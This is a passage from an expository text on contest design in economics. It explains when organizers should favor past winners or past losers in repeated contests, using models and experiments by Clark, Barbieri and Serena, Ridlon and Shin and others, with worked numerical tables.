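A past winner can have an advantage even when the rules are unbiased. For example, the winning sales agent may get better training and so sell more per hour. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2012), in *Motivating over Time*, model this as a fall in the winner's cost per unit of effort from 1 to a. The first-round winner's chance of winning the second round is 1/(1 + a), so a smaller a means a larger advantage, and a = 1/3 again gives odds of 3 to 1.

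Clark and colleagues count units of effort, such as sales calls made, instead of what the effort costs the contestants. Total effort in units is 2/(1 + a), and it keeps rising as the advantage grows:

| Winner's cost per unit, a | Total units | Total cost to both contestants | Average payoff per contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 1.125 | 0.438 |
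| 1/10 | 1.82 | 1.074 | 0.463 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 2 | Close to 1 | Close to 0.5 |

The two measures differ because the advantage reduces the sacrifice each call requires, so the winner can make more calls while sacrificing less overall. When a is very small, the winner makes a great many calls in the second round with almost no sacrifice, and the loser gives up. A manager who wants sales would want the largest possible advantage. But once a falls below 1/3, the additional sales come from better technique, while the contestants' total sacrifice falls.

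The difference matters when a firm chooses between helping the winner and hindering the loser. Suppose it leaves the winner's cost at 1 and triples the loser's, perhaps by adding paperwork. The odds are again 3 to 1, and the agents again spend 1.125 in total. But they produce only 1.00 units, the same as without any advantage. Clark and colleagues find more generally that adding a disadvantage for the loser lowers total units.

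The prizes total 2 regardless of effort, so more effort lowers the contestants' average payoff, which reaches its minimum of 7/16 at a = 1/3. Before the first round, both contestants would prefer that winning brought no advantage, but after it the winner prefers to have the advantage. Average payoffs rise again when the advantage is very large, because the contestants then compete hard in only one round.

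#### More than two contestants

The gain from favoring the winner shrinks as the field grows. In Clark and colleagues' formulas for n contestants, total spending peaks at a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). The best weight on the winner's effort, 1/a, falls from 3 with two contestants to 2.5 with three and approaches 2 as the field grows. Compared with neutral rules, the best advantage raises total spending by 12.5 percent with two contestants, 8.3 percent with three and 2.5 percent with ten. Ten contestants already spend 90 percent of the prize money under neutral rules, so there is little left to gain.

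#### Contestants who start unequal

The stronger contestant will probably win the first round, and an advantage for the winner then widens the gap. But the weaker contestant may win instead, and could use the advantage to catch up. Clark and colleagues find that this prospect makes the weaker contestant try harder if the initial gap is small, but that a bigger advantage makes the weaker contestant try less if the initial gap is large.

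In the two-round Tullock contest, whether favoring the first winner raises total spending depends on how unequal the agents are. Suppose an hour of one agent's work is worth two hours of the other's from the start. Total spending is 0.89 under neutral rules, and tripling the weight of the first winner's effort raises it to about 0.93. If the stronger agent's hour is worth three hours, the same rule lowers total spending from 0.75 to 0.71. Once that hour is worth more than about 2.8 hours, even a slight advantage for the winner lowers the total.

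So the contestants don't have to be nearly identical in this model, though the gain shrinks quickly as they become less equal. This fits Ridlon and Shin's finding on sales agents of unequal ability, whose manager can judge ability only from the first result.

### How to design the link between rounds

A designer who can't change the size of the advantage may still be able to move prize money between rounds. With two equal contestants and neutral rules, total effort in a Tullock contest is half the prize money, however the designer splits it between rounds. Clark and colleagues show that with a win advantage, the designer should put all the money into the second round. At odds of 3 to 1, this raises total effort from 1.125 to 1.25.

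The first round then has no prize, but the agents still spend 0.5 competing for the better position in the second. The second-round prize therefore motivates effort in both rounds, because agents compete first for an advantage in winning it and then for the prize itself. Clark and colleagues suggest that sales managers should therefore offer a promotion at the end of a season instead of equal awards along the way.

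In Möller's (2012) *Incentives versus competitive balance*, as Clark and colleagues describe it, the winner of the first round has to invest the prize in better technology for the second round and can't enjoy it directly. Raising the first prize to motivate early effort therefore makes the second round less even.

#### Counting the margin of victory

In these models, a narrow win brings the same advantage as a large one. In Klein and Schmutzler's model, the manager instead multiplies the first-round margin by a chosen weight and carries the result into the second round. In Meyer's model, the employer fixes the size of the bias in advance.

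When the cost of effort rises with its square and the noise follows a normal distribution, Klein and Schmutzler find that the manager should again offer a single late prize. The best weight on the first round, relative to the second, is the variance of the second round's noise divided by that of the first. The rounds should therefore count equally if they are equally noisy, and the first should count half as much as the second if its noise has twice the variance. The agents then do at least 41 percent more work than in two separate contests with the same total prize money.

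Their later laboratory test gave much less. Klein and Schmutzler had 96 participants compete in pairs under three sets of rules, with equal noise in both rounds and the same total prize money throughout:

| Rules | Predicted average effort | Observed average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate contests with equal prizes | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| Equal prizes, but the second also counts the first result | 27.4 | 31.6 |
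| One late prize that counts both results equally | 32.1 | 34.5 |

Counting past performance did not by itself change total effort, although the theory predicted a gain of about 21 percent. It did shift effort from the second round to the first, as predicted. The single late prize raised effort by about 10 percent. The gains were small largely because participants in the separate contests worked much harder than predicted, which left less room for better rules to increase effort. This is direct evidence that a designer shouldn't count on the full theoretical gain from favoring past winners.

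#### Dividing the prize

Beviá and Corchón (2010), in *Endogenous Strength in Conflicts*, study rivals who divide a prize instead of competing for all of it. Their main example is a war over territory, where a country's strength in the second period depends on the share of land it held after the first. When this link is as strong as their model allows and the future counts as much as the present, two equal rivals together spend the entire value of the first period's prize in that period. In the second period they spend half the prize, as they would in a single contest.

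With a prize of 1 in each period, total effort is thus 1.5, compared with 1.125 under the best winner-take-all advantage. Both rivals fight for additional territory because it would make them stronger later, but their efforts cancel out. They therefore enter the second period as equals, and neither has a lead that would discourage effort.

The result depends on luck playing no part in how the rivals divide the prize. Beviá and Corchón acknowledge that chance matters in real wars, and a lucky first battle would leave one side ahead. In their model, a country with half its rival's strength still spends more in the first period than it would in a single contest, but a much weaker one spends less because of a discouragement effect.

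Buyers of services can use a similar link when a contract can't enforce effort. *Moral Hazard in Repeated Procurement of Services* (Esteve-González) models a firm that provides a service and later competes to keep the job. The buyer decides how much the firm's past effort will count in that competition, which gives the firm a reason to do good work now.

### Keeping the promise

After the first round, a manager who has promised the winner an advantage is tempted to break the promise and make the second round even. If the agents expect this, they compete in the first round for the bonus alone, and total effort falls from 1.125 back to 1, so the manager would prefer to be unable to break the promise.

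A manager who reports the first-round result faces a similar temptation. Klein and Schmutzler point out that agents work hardest in the second round when they believe they are tied, so the manager has a reason to announce a tie every time. They suggest having someone with no stake in the outcome report the result instead.

Some ways of favoring the winner are easier to promise credibly than others. If a firm must give its one good territory to one of two equal agents, second-round effort is the same whoever gets it, so the manager loses nothing by giving it to the winner. A promise to count only a third of the loser's sales is less credible, because the manager would gain by dropping it. An advantage that comes from winning itself, such as experience or a better reputation with customers, requires no promise, though the manager may be tempted to offset it later.

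Contestants also have to care enough about the second round. If the agents value next quarter's payoffs half as much as today's, the best odds to give the first winner fall from 3-to-1 to 5-to-3, and the gain in total effort falls from 12.5 percent to about 3 percent. The prospect of a better territory next year does little to motivate an agent who expects to leave the firm soon.

Finally, this result depends on the second round taking place no matter who wins the first. A best-of-three series can end before the third match, and Barbieri and Serena find that in such a series the designer should favor the loser of the first match.

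## What happens when each win adds to the winner's advantage?

A past win can help only once in a two-round contest, but over many rounds advantages can accumulate, as when a research group uses one grant to do the work that wins it the next. Clark and colleagues study a series of this kind and find that a player who loses a few early rounds keeps trying and eventually exerts more effort than the leader. In their model, the advantage from winning does not change total effort.

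### How the series works

Two equally able contestants compete in T all-pay auctions, each with a prize of v. Every win adds a head start of s to the winner's score in all later rounds. The two contestants' wins offset each other, so a contestant who is M wins ahead has a head start of Ms. If s = 0.1, a contestant who has won four rounds and lost one begins the sixth with a head start of 0.3.

In the model, s must be smaller than v/(T − 1), so even a contestant who has won every earlier round has a head start worth less than the prize. The trailing contestant can therefore still overtake them at a cost below v.

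A head start lets the leader ease off and discourages the contestant who is behind, but it reduces the leader's effort more than the other contestant's.

The second force is the leader's extra stake in staying ahead. Winning a round leaves the leader two wins better off than losing it, which is worth 2s in each of the T − t rounds after round t. Winning is therefore worth v + 2s(T − t) to the leader. It is worth only v to the laggard, because even after winning the laggard would be behind or level, and in this model a contestant in either position expects no net gain from later rounds. The leader's extra stake does not depend on the size of the lead, and it shrinks to zero by the last round.

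This extra stake lowers the laggard's effort but leaves the leader's unchanged. In equilibrium, each contestant chooses effort at random in a way that leaves the other with no clearly better option. The leader's choices therefore depend on what the laggard can win, which is still v, while the laggard's depend on what the leader can win, which has grown. The laggard stays out more often, because if it competed as often as before, the leader would always make the highest useful effort, and the laggard would then do better to stay out.

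For a lead of at least one win, the two forces give these average efforts in round t:

leader's effort = (v − Ms)² / 2v

laggard's effort = (v² − (Ms)²) / (2[v + 2s(T − t)])

When the score is level, both contestants compete for the prize and for the lead. Their total effort is then v + ½s(T − t)(T − t + 1).

### Three rounds, solved backwards

In a three-round contest with a prize of 1 in each round and s = 0.1, a contestant who enters the last round two wins ahead has a head start of 0.2 and an expected payoff of 0.2 in that round. If the contestants are level, each has an expected payoff of zero.

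Winning the second round is therefore worth 1.2 to the leader and 1 to the laggard. The leader makes no effort one time in ten, and the laggard makes none one time in four. When the laggard competes, their effort is at least 0.1, since anything less couldn't overcome the head start. The average effort is 0.405 for the leader and 0.4125 for the laggard.

Before the second round, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3 from the rest of the series and the laggard expects zero. Winning the first round is therefore worth 1.3, which is its prize of 1 plus the 0.3 from leading, and the contestants together spend 1.3 trying to win it.

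| Round | Position | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Level | – | – | 1.30 |
| Two | One ahead | 0.405 | 0.4125 | 0.8175 |
| Three | Level | – | – | 1.00 |
| Three | Two ahead | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The laggard wins the second round with probability 0.4125, so expected effort in the third round is 0.4125 × 1 + 0.5875 × 0.8 = 0.8825. Expected effort over the series is 1.3 + 0.8175 + 0.8825 = 3, the same as in three separate auctions without a head start.

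### Why total effort stays the same

As in a best-of-three series of all-pay auctions, equal rivals start with an expected payoff of zero, so their expected efforts must add up to the total prize money, vT. This holds for any s within the model's limit. A larger advantage only moves effort toward the start:

| Head start per win | Effort, round one | Effort, round two | Average effort, round three | Total |
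|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Just under 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 3 |

In a contest with two Tullock rounds, a win advantage can raise total effort because contestants then spend on effort some of the prize money they would otherwise keep. Equal rivals in all-pay auctions have no such surplus, so an advantage cannot raise total effort this way. A designer may still care when the effort is made, for example because early research is more useful than late research.

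The result also depends on the contestants having to compete for the first lead. Suppose one of them instead started with a lead of one win and two rounds left to play. Total effort over those rounds would be 1.7, compared with 2 if they started level. The difference of 0.3 is the leader's expected payoff. In the full series, both contestants put extra effort into the first round to win that payoff, which offsets the lower effort later.

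### How a contestant who keeps losing comes to outspend the leader

Clark and colleagues illustrate the laggard's behavior with a series of eight rounds, a prize of 1 in each and a head start of 0.05 per win. They follow a contestant who loses every time, whom they call the "unluckiest loser." Their formulas give these average efforts:

| Round | Leader's lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
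|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

In the second round, the leader has a lot to protect because six more rounds follow, and the laggard is more discouraged than the leader. As the end approaches, the leader has less future advantage to defend, and the laggard competes more often. The leader's growing head start also lets it spend less. From the fifth round on, the laggard spends more than the leader.

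Because the laggard's expected payoff is zero and the prize is 1, their chance of winning each round equals their average effort. After seven straight losses, they still win the eighth round 44 percent of the time, so their average effort is 0.44, compared with 0.5 in a single auction without head starts. They exert more effort than the leader mainly because the leader has reduced their own effort so much.

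The size of the deficit matters in a similar way. In the sixth round, a laggard who is one win behind exerts an effort of 0.42, less than the leader's 0.45. A laggard who is three wins behind exerts almost the same effort, 0.41, but the leader exerts only 0.36.

In general, the laggard spends more than the leader if T − t < vM/(v − Ms). This is more likely when few rounds remain, when the lead is large, when each win brings a bigger head start and when the prize is small. The condition always holds in the last round. In a series of 15 rounds with the same prize and head start, someone who keeps losing outspends the leader from the seventh round on. If contestants discount future payoffs, the laggard tries harder in the earlier rounds too, because the leader's future advantage is worth less.

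Effort rises sharply again whenever the score returns to level. In the eight-round example, the contestants' combined effort averages 2.4 in the first round and, if they are level, 1.75 in the third, 1.3 in the fifth and 1.05 in the seventh. Average efforts over all eight rounds add up to about 7.3 if one side wins every round, and about 9.9 if the score returns to level after every second round. Expected total effort across all possible paths is 8, so a close series can easily draw more effort than its prizes are worth.

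### When a lead becomes unassailable

The laggard keeps trying only while the leader's head start, Ms, is smaller than the prize, v. Once Ms reaches v, overtaking the leader would take at least as much effort as the prize is worth, so the laggard stops trying and the leader wins without effort.

With a prize of 1 and s = 0.05, this takes a lead of 20 wins, which is impossible in eight rounds but possible in a series of 21 or more. If every round has the same prize, the lead is then permanent, because the leader wins each remaining round without any effort.

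In an endless series, the contestants thus compete for an unlimited stream of free prizes. A laggard who is 19 wins behind must overcome a head start of 0.95 to win a prize of 1, and spends at most about 0.05 on average. Clark and colleagues only sketch this case, but they conclude that it resembles a race for a single large prize, where a lasting lead discourages the laggard. Their finding that the laggard eventually tries harder no longer applies.

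Small prizes can have the same effect in a short series. Clark and colleagues let a designer divide a total prize of 1 among three rounds. With s = 0.1, the contestants give up on the second round if its prize is 0.1 or less. In the third, they give up if one side is two wins ahead and the prize is 0.2 or less. The formulas give these efforts for four ways of dividing the money:

| Prizes in rounds one, two and three | Effort, round one | Effort, round two | Average effort, round three |
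|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One third each | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the first round decides everything. In the second row, the loser of the first round doesn't compete for the second prize but returns for the large final one, even though the leader is by then two wins ahead. So a player who has fallen behind and stops trying in one round may still compete in a later one.

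Total effort is 1 in every row. An unassailable lead does not reduce total effort in this three-round case, because contestants foresee it and exert more effort beforehand. But a designer who needs effort in every round has to keep the later prizes large enough for the trailing contestant to find a comeback worthwhile.

### Head starts and handicaps

A past win could handicap the loser instead of giving the winner a head start. Kirkegaard (2008), in *Favoritism in Contests*, shows that a handicap does not cancel out a head start at every level of effort. Suppose a contestant has a head start of 0.1 and a handicap of 20 percent, so their score is 0.1 plus 80 percent of their effort. At an effort of 0.5, the two biases offset each other. At an effort of 0.2, the contestant scores 0.26 and is still favored, while at an effort of 1 they score only 0.9.

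Clark and colleagues extend their model to allow handicaps. In the three-round example, let each net win reduce the effect of the laggard's effort by 10 percent of its normal value instead of giving the leader 0.1:

| | Head start | Handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, round one | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Leader's effort, round two | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Laggard's effort, round two | 0.4125 | 0.375 |
| Leader's effort when two ahead, round three | 0.32 | 0.40 |
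| Laggard's effort when two behind, round three | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Expected total over the series | 3 | 3 |

A handicap makes each unit of the laggard's effort achieve less. Unlike a head start, it gives the leader no automatic points, so the leader has to keep working. Total effort again equals the prize money, but the laggard no longer exerts more effort than the leader in any round.

The model also allows an advantage that is partly a head start and partly a handicap. In this example, the laggard tries harder than the leader in the second round only if the head start is more than 90% of the advantage. The finding that laggards try harder therefore depends heavily on the kind of advantage winners gain. It fits an incumbent who begins with a fixed block of loyal voters better than a firm whose rivals have become less productive.

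### Advantages from past effort or investment

Contestants can also gain an advantage without winning, for example through practice. Clark and Nilssen (2010), in *Learning by Doing in Contests*, call this an effort advantage, as opposed to a win advantage. They study two Tullock rounds in which each contestant's effort in the first round lowers their cost per unit of effort in the second, whether or not they win the first.

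If the contestants are equally able, both learn the same amount and enter the second round as equals, so neither is discouraged by being behind. They spend half the second-round prize in that round however much they have learned. Learning raises spending only in the first round, where each contestant works harder to avoid falling behind.

In one version, effort a in the first round reduces the cost of each unit of second-round effort from 1 to 1/(1 + ka), where k measures how fast contestants learn. Clark and Nilssen find that a designer who wants to maximize the units of effort should divide the prize money almost equally when k is close to zero, put more into the second round as k rises, and put all of it there once k exceeds about 9.7. With k = 10 and a total prize of 1, each contestant then spends 0.15 in the first round purely to learn, which cuts their later cost per unit to 0.4. Together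 they spend 0.8, compared with 0.5 if they couldn't learn. As k grows further, their spending approaches the whole prize.

#### Buying a head start

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), Goel, Yan and Zeidel study a contest in which a single prize worth 1 goes to whoever spends more in total over two stages. Whoever spends more in the first stage therefore starts the second with a lead equal to the difference in spending.

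Suppose one contestant spends 0.3 in the first stage, the other spends nothing, and both see this. In the second stage, the leader spends 0.245 on average and the laggard 0.455. Total spending averages 0.3 + 0.245 + 0.455 = 1, the value of the prize. The leader's advantage in the second stage is worth 0.3, the same amount the leader spent to get it. Goel and colleagues prove that total spending equals the prize in every equilibrium where the contestants don't randomize in the first stage. For a wide range of rules, it makes no difference how much contestants learn about each other's first-stage spending.

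These equilibria require at least one contestant to spend nothing in the first stage. If both spend 0.3, their spending cancels out and they compete for the prize as if they had just begun. Average total spending is then 1.6, and each contestant expects to lose 0.3.

In a laboratory test with 180 participants, Goel and colleagues compared four rules for what participants learned about each other's first bids. Total spending exceeded the prize by 7 to 9 percent under every rule, with no significant differences between them. Head starts discouraged participants less than predicted. When participants saw the exact first bids, a head start worth 10 percent of the prize should in theory have made either side 10 percentage points more likely to stop bidding, but the estimated increase was about 3.5 points. Participants who had already spent more were also less likely to stop, even when they had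 no theoretical reason to continue.

An investment can instead make a contestant's later effort more productive. Clark, Kundu and Nilssen (2025), in *Investment and endogenous efficiency in a contest*, let two contestants who value a prize differently invest in this way before an all-pay auction. At most one of them invests, which widens the existing gap if the investor is the one who values the prize more and reverses the advantage otherwise. In both cases, effort in the auction is lower than if nobody could invest. Part of the competition has moved to the investment stage, so lower effort in the auction need not mean that the contestants spend less overall.

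Overall spending depends largely on how rivals settle who invests. *Contests with Investment* (Münster 2006) studies contestants who can pay to lower their cost of effort before an all-pay auction. When they invest at the same time, some equilibria have unequal investments, and the contestants keep part of the prize's value. In others, both randomize their investments in the same way and together spend the prize's full value. If one contestant can invest first, they invest enough to deter the other from investing at all.

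## When does favoring the past loser work better?

Helping a past loser can raise total effort when one prize depends on a series of contests that an early lead might cut short. It can also raise total effort when contestants differ a lot in ability but the designer can't tell who is more able.

### A catch-up rule in a best-of-three contest

Barbieri and Serena look for the rules that draw the most effort from two equally able players in a best-of-three series of Tullock contests. The designer can weight the players' efforts differently in each match, and the weights can depend on the score. Barbieri and Serena prove that the only optimal rules keep the first and third matches neutral and count the first-match loser's effort three times in the second match.

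The weight is three because the leader has three times as much to gain from the second match as the laggard (3/4 of the prize against 1/4). Tripling the laggard's weight offsets this, so each player wins the second match half the time. For a prize of 1, expected effort changes as follows:

| Match | Neutral rules | Loser's effort tripled in match two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21/64 | 12/64 |
| Second | 12/64 | 16/64 |
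| Third | 8/64 | 16/64 |
| Total | 41/64 | 44/64 |

Players put less effort into the first match because a lead is worth less. A player who is one match ahead now expects a payoff of 28/64 instead of 43/64, and a player who is one behind expects 4/64 instead of 1/64. The value of winning the first match therefore falls from 42/64 to 24/64. Total effort in an even match is half the value of winning, so total effort in the first match falls by 9/64.

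Effort in the second match rises by 4/64 because the odds are now even. The third match draws no more effort than before if it takes place, but the chance that it takes place doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, which adds 8/64. The two gains together exceed the loss by 3/64, so total effort rises by about 7 percent.

Under this rule, the first winner still takes the series three times in four, compared with seven in eight under neutral rules. Before the series starts, each player expects a payoff of about 0.156 instead of 0.180, because the players spend more on the same prize.

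### Why two separate prizes call for the opposite rule

When two equal agents compete for a bonus in each of two rounds, the designer should give the past winner the threefold weight. Barbieri and Serena attribute the difference to the chance that a best-of-three series ends after two matches.

Let q be the laggard's chance of winning the second match, and keep the other two matches neutral. Expected effort is then (1 − q)(2 − q)/4 in the first match, q(1 − q) in the second and q/2 in the third. These add up to

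total effort = 1/2 + ¾·q(1 − q)

which is highest when q is one half.

Suppose the second match is even, and the designer shifts one percentage point of winning chance from the laggard to the leader. First-match effort rises by about 0.005 because a lead is worth more. But expected effort in the deciding match falls by 0.005 because that match is less likely to happen, and second-match effort falls by 0.0001 because the match is no longer quite even. With two separate prizes, the same shift raises first-round effort by 0.01, and there is no third match in which effort could fall.

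| Rule in match two | Laggard's chance of winning it | Effort, match one | Effort, match two | Effort, match three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's effort counts 3 times | 10% | 0.428 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.568 |
| Neutral | 25% | 0.328 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.641 |
| Loser's effort counts 3 times | 50% | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.688 |
| Loser's effort counts 9 times | 75% | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.641 |
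| Loser always wins | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A neutral series already gives the leader odds of 3 to 1 in the second match. Those are the best odds to give the first winner when there are two separate prizes, but they are too generous to the leader in a series.

Helping the loser of the first match beyond even odds makes a deciding third match even more likely, but the second match then becomes lopsided in the loser's favor, and the players again put less effort into it. An early lead also becomes even less valuable. Raising the weight from 3 to 9 increases effort in the third match by 8/64 but reduces it by 7/64 in the first and 4/64 in the second. At the extreme, the loser of the first match is certain to win the second, so the first two matches don't affect who wins the contest and the players save their effort for the third.

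#### The temptation to help too much

As with a promised win advantage, the organizer has a reason to change the rule after the first match. Counting the loser's effort nine times would then maximize effort in the remaining matches, raising it from 0.50 to 0.56.

If the players expect the organizer to help the loser too much, they work less in the first match, and total effort is 41/64, the same as under neutral rules. An organizer who can't resist doing this therefore gains nothing from a catch-up rule.

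### Longer series and the role of luck

For a best-of-five series, Barbieri and Serena find the best rule numerically. It counts the trailing player's effort three times when they are one match behind and nine times when they are two behind, which makes every match even.

Tripling the trailing player's weight for each match they are behind also keeps longer series even, and the effect on effort grows with the length of the series. In an even Tullock match, a player's expected gain over losing, net of effort, is a quarter of the difference in value between winning and losing. Their expected payoff before the match is therefore three quarters of their payoff after a loss plus one quarter of their payoff after a win. As a share of the prize, a player's payoff at the start thus equals the chance that someone who wins each match with probability 1/4 would win the series. This is 10/64 in a best-of-three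 and about 0.10 in a best-of-five, and it approaches zero as the series gets longer.

| Series | Total effort, neutral rules | Total effort, weight tripled for each match behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-three | 0.641 | 0.688 |
| Best-of-five | 0.638 | 0.793 |
| Best-of-99 | 0.632 | Above 0.999 |

Deng and colleagues found a limit on total effort in long best-of-n contests, assuming that each battle is neutral. A strong enough catch-up rule removes the limit. But the weights soon become hard to imagine in practice, because a player four battles behind would need each unit of effort to count 81 times.

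The loser needs less help when luck matters more, because an early lead is then less discouraging. With an exponent of one half on effort, the best weight for the loser in a best-of-three contest falls from 3 to about 1.3. When luck matters very little (an exponent above 2), helping the first loser has no effect on total effort, because equal players already spend the full value of the prize under neutral rules, as they do in a series of all-pay auctions.

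The case for catch-up rules also depends on even matches drawing more effort than uneven ones. Drugov and Ryvkin show that this is not true in every contest model.

#### Other aims and unequal players

An organizer who hopes for a world record may care only about the effort of whoever wins the series. Barbieri and Serena calculate that the first-match loser's effort should then be multiplied by about 2.4 in the second match, instead of by three. The leader works about three times as hard as the laggard in that match, so the organizer prefers to give the leader a slightly better than even chance of winning it, about 56 percent.

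If the players differ only in how productive their effort is, the best rule cancels that difference in every match and then triples the weight of the player who lost the first match. If they value the prize differently or one finds effort harder, making every match even is no longer best. When these differences are small, the best rule moves the odds of winning the series toward even, but not all the way.

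### When the organizer must fix the biases before play

Some organizers can't make the rules depend on results. For example, a league may have to decide before a series begins that the team playing at home in the first match will play away in the second, whoever wins. Barbieri and Serena show that such an organizer should still not treat two equal players alike in each match.

Under a simple alternating rule, player X's effort is multiplied by α in the first match, Y's is multiplied by α in the second, and the third match is neutral. Total effort has a local minimum at α = 1, where all three matches are neutral, so a small bias in either direction raises it. The α that maximizes total effort is between 4.2 and 4.3.

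With this bias, X wins the first match about 66 percent of the time. If X wins, the rules then disadvantage X, and Y draws level about 58 percent of the time. If Y wins the first match, Y is ahead and favored, and X draws level only about 7 percent of the time. Because X is more likely to win the first match, the chance of a deciding match rises from 25 to 41 percent.

| | Neutral rules | Best alternating rule |
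|---|---|---|
| Effort, match one | 0.328 | 0.265 |
| Effort, match two | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| Effort, match three | 0.125 | 0.206 |
| Total | 0.641 | 0.655 |

The alternating rule is a rough substitute for a catch-up rule, which responds to the actual result. It helps the player who will probably be behind after the first match, but it makes things worse when that player wins the match. It therefore achieves less than a third of the catch-up rule's gain.

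In Barbieri and Serena's numerical solution, an organizer who can choose all three biases freely favors X about fivefold in the first match, then Y threefold in the second and by about a third in the deciding match. This raises total effort only a little further, to about 0.658. X wins the series slightly less than half the time, but tossing a coin to decide who is X gives both players an equal chance of winning before the toss.

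If one player is slightly more productive, the organizer gets more effort by always favoring the stronger player first and the weaker one second than by tossing a coin. Under the best alternating rule, the stronger player is less likely to win the series.

Biases fixed in advance are also less reliable than a catch-up rule. If the exponent on effort is below about 0.8, the best rule fixed in advance is neutral, while the best catch-up rule still helps whoever lost first.

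In volleyball, the teams take turns serving first in the early sets, whoever wins them, but in badminton the winner of a game serves first in the next one. Barbieri and Serena cite an analysis of the 2016 Olympics that found serving was an advantage in singles and a disadvantage in doubles. If that is right, the badminton rule favors the past winner in singles and the past loser in doubles.

### When the manager doesn't know who is abler

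A loss between equally able players reflects only bad luck, but when abilities differ it may also be a sign that the loser is weaker. In *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests*, Ridlon and Shin model a sales manager who doesn't know which of two employees is stronger and can judge only from the first result. As Barbieri and Serena describe the model, the employees compete for a fixed prize in each of two Tullock rounds. The manager commits to a bias beforehand and decides after the first round who receives it.

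A calculation for the two sales agents, with a bonus of 1 in each quarter, shows the switch that Ridlon and Shin found, from favoring the first winner when abilities are similar to favoring the first loser when they differ enough. Suppose the manager doubles the weight of one agent's effort in the second quarter:

| Value of an hour of the stronger agent's work, in hours of the weaker agent's | Total effort, first winner favored | Total effort, neutral | Total effort, first loser favored |
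|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

When an hour of the stronger agent's work is worth three hours of the weaker agent's, doubling either agent's weight is too much, but giving the first loser slight help raises the total a little.

At a ratio of four, the stronger agent wins the first quarter about three times in four. The rule then reduces their odds in the second quarter from 4:1 to 2:1, which raises effort. When the weaker agent wins first, the rule instead raises the stronger agent's odds to 8:1, and effort falls. The manager should accept this risk because the first result usually identifies the weaker agent correctly.

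Favoring the loser works here because losing suggests lower ability. If the manager knew who was weaker, they could count that agent's work four times in both quarters and raise total effort to 1.00. The agents would then compete as equals, so the manager could also favor the first winner and raise the total to 1.125. A manager with better information about ability may therefore want to help the weaker agent throughout but still reward an early win.

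### What it costs to help losers

Any promise to help the loser of an early round gives both sides less reason to win it. In a similar problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, employees hold back because good results now will bring tougher terms later.

When two sales agents are equal, a catch-up rule lowers effort in both quarters. Doubling the first-quarter loser's weight in the second quarter lowers effort from 0.50 to 0.33 in the first quarter and from 0.50 to 0.44 in the second. Second-quarter effort falls because the agents would have been evenly matched without the rule.

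Favoring the past loser reduces first-quarter effort much less when one agent is four times as productive as the other. First-quarter effort falls from 0.32 to 0.30, while second-quarter effort rises from 0.32 to 0.38. The value of winning the first quarter falls from 1 to 0.65 for the stronger agent but only to 0.90 for the weaker one, who would probably lose the second quarter anyway. The stronger agent therefore reduces its effort more, which makes the first quarter closer and limits the fall in effort.

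How much the designer loses also depends on what other benefits an early win brings. In *Optimal Timing in Competition for Advantage*, Protopappas (2025) studies two unequal players who compete for a prize awarded only in the second stage. The winner of the first stage has a lower cost of effort in the second. When the players choose their first-stage efforts at the same time, a larger advantage makes both try harder in that stage.

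Without the advantage, neither player in this model would try in the first stage. If the designer helped the loser instead, both would prefer to lose that stage, a familiar problem in sports leagues. A best-of-three series avoids this because the first win always counts toward the prize. Even if the loser of the first match were certain to win the second, winning the first would bring no benefit, but it would be no worse than losing.

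Losers may also differ in how much help they need. In an experiment, Klein and Schmutzler found a "revenge effect" in repeated contests with small prizes, where laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first round. When there was instead one large prize, awarded partly on past performance, laggards were intimidated. This fits the theoretical case for using catch-up rules only when an early loss puts the whole prize at risk.

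A designer may care more about identifying the contestant with higher ability than about total effort. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) show in *Selecting the Best* that the best way to do this is to favor contestants who perform well early, even when luck affects results far more than differences in ability do. The table compares this case with the main results on effort.

| Setting | Whom to favor | Source |
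|---|---|---|
| Two rounds with a prize in each, similar abilities | The first winner | Meyer; Ridlon and Shin |
| Two rounds with a prize in each, very different abilities, manager can't tell who is abler | The first loser | Ridlon and Shin |
| Best-of-three Tullock contest, equal abilities | The loser of the first match | Barbieri and Serena |
| The same contest, biases fixed before play | One player in the first match, the other in the second | Barbieri and Serena |
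| Best-of-three contest with very little luck, equal abilities | Neither, since helping the first loser doesn't change total effort | Barbieri and Serena |
| Choosing the abler of two contestants | The early strong performer | Drugov and colleagues |

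## Does favoring early winners help pick the better contestant?

A firm that uses a contest to decide on a promotion may care more about choosing the abler person than about total effort. Favoring the early winner can serve this aim too. Meyer justified favoring the early winner among equally able employees on the grounds that it makes them work harder. When abilities differ, a separate argument is based on what the firm learns from each result.

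### Why a neutral second round teaches the firm so little

Meyer (1991), in *Learning from Coarse Information*, models an organization that has to promote one of two workers and sees only who did better in each round, not by how much. Suppose one of the two sales agents is more able, but nobody knows which, and the firm will promote one of them after two quarters.

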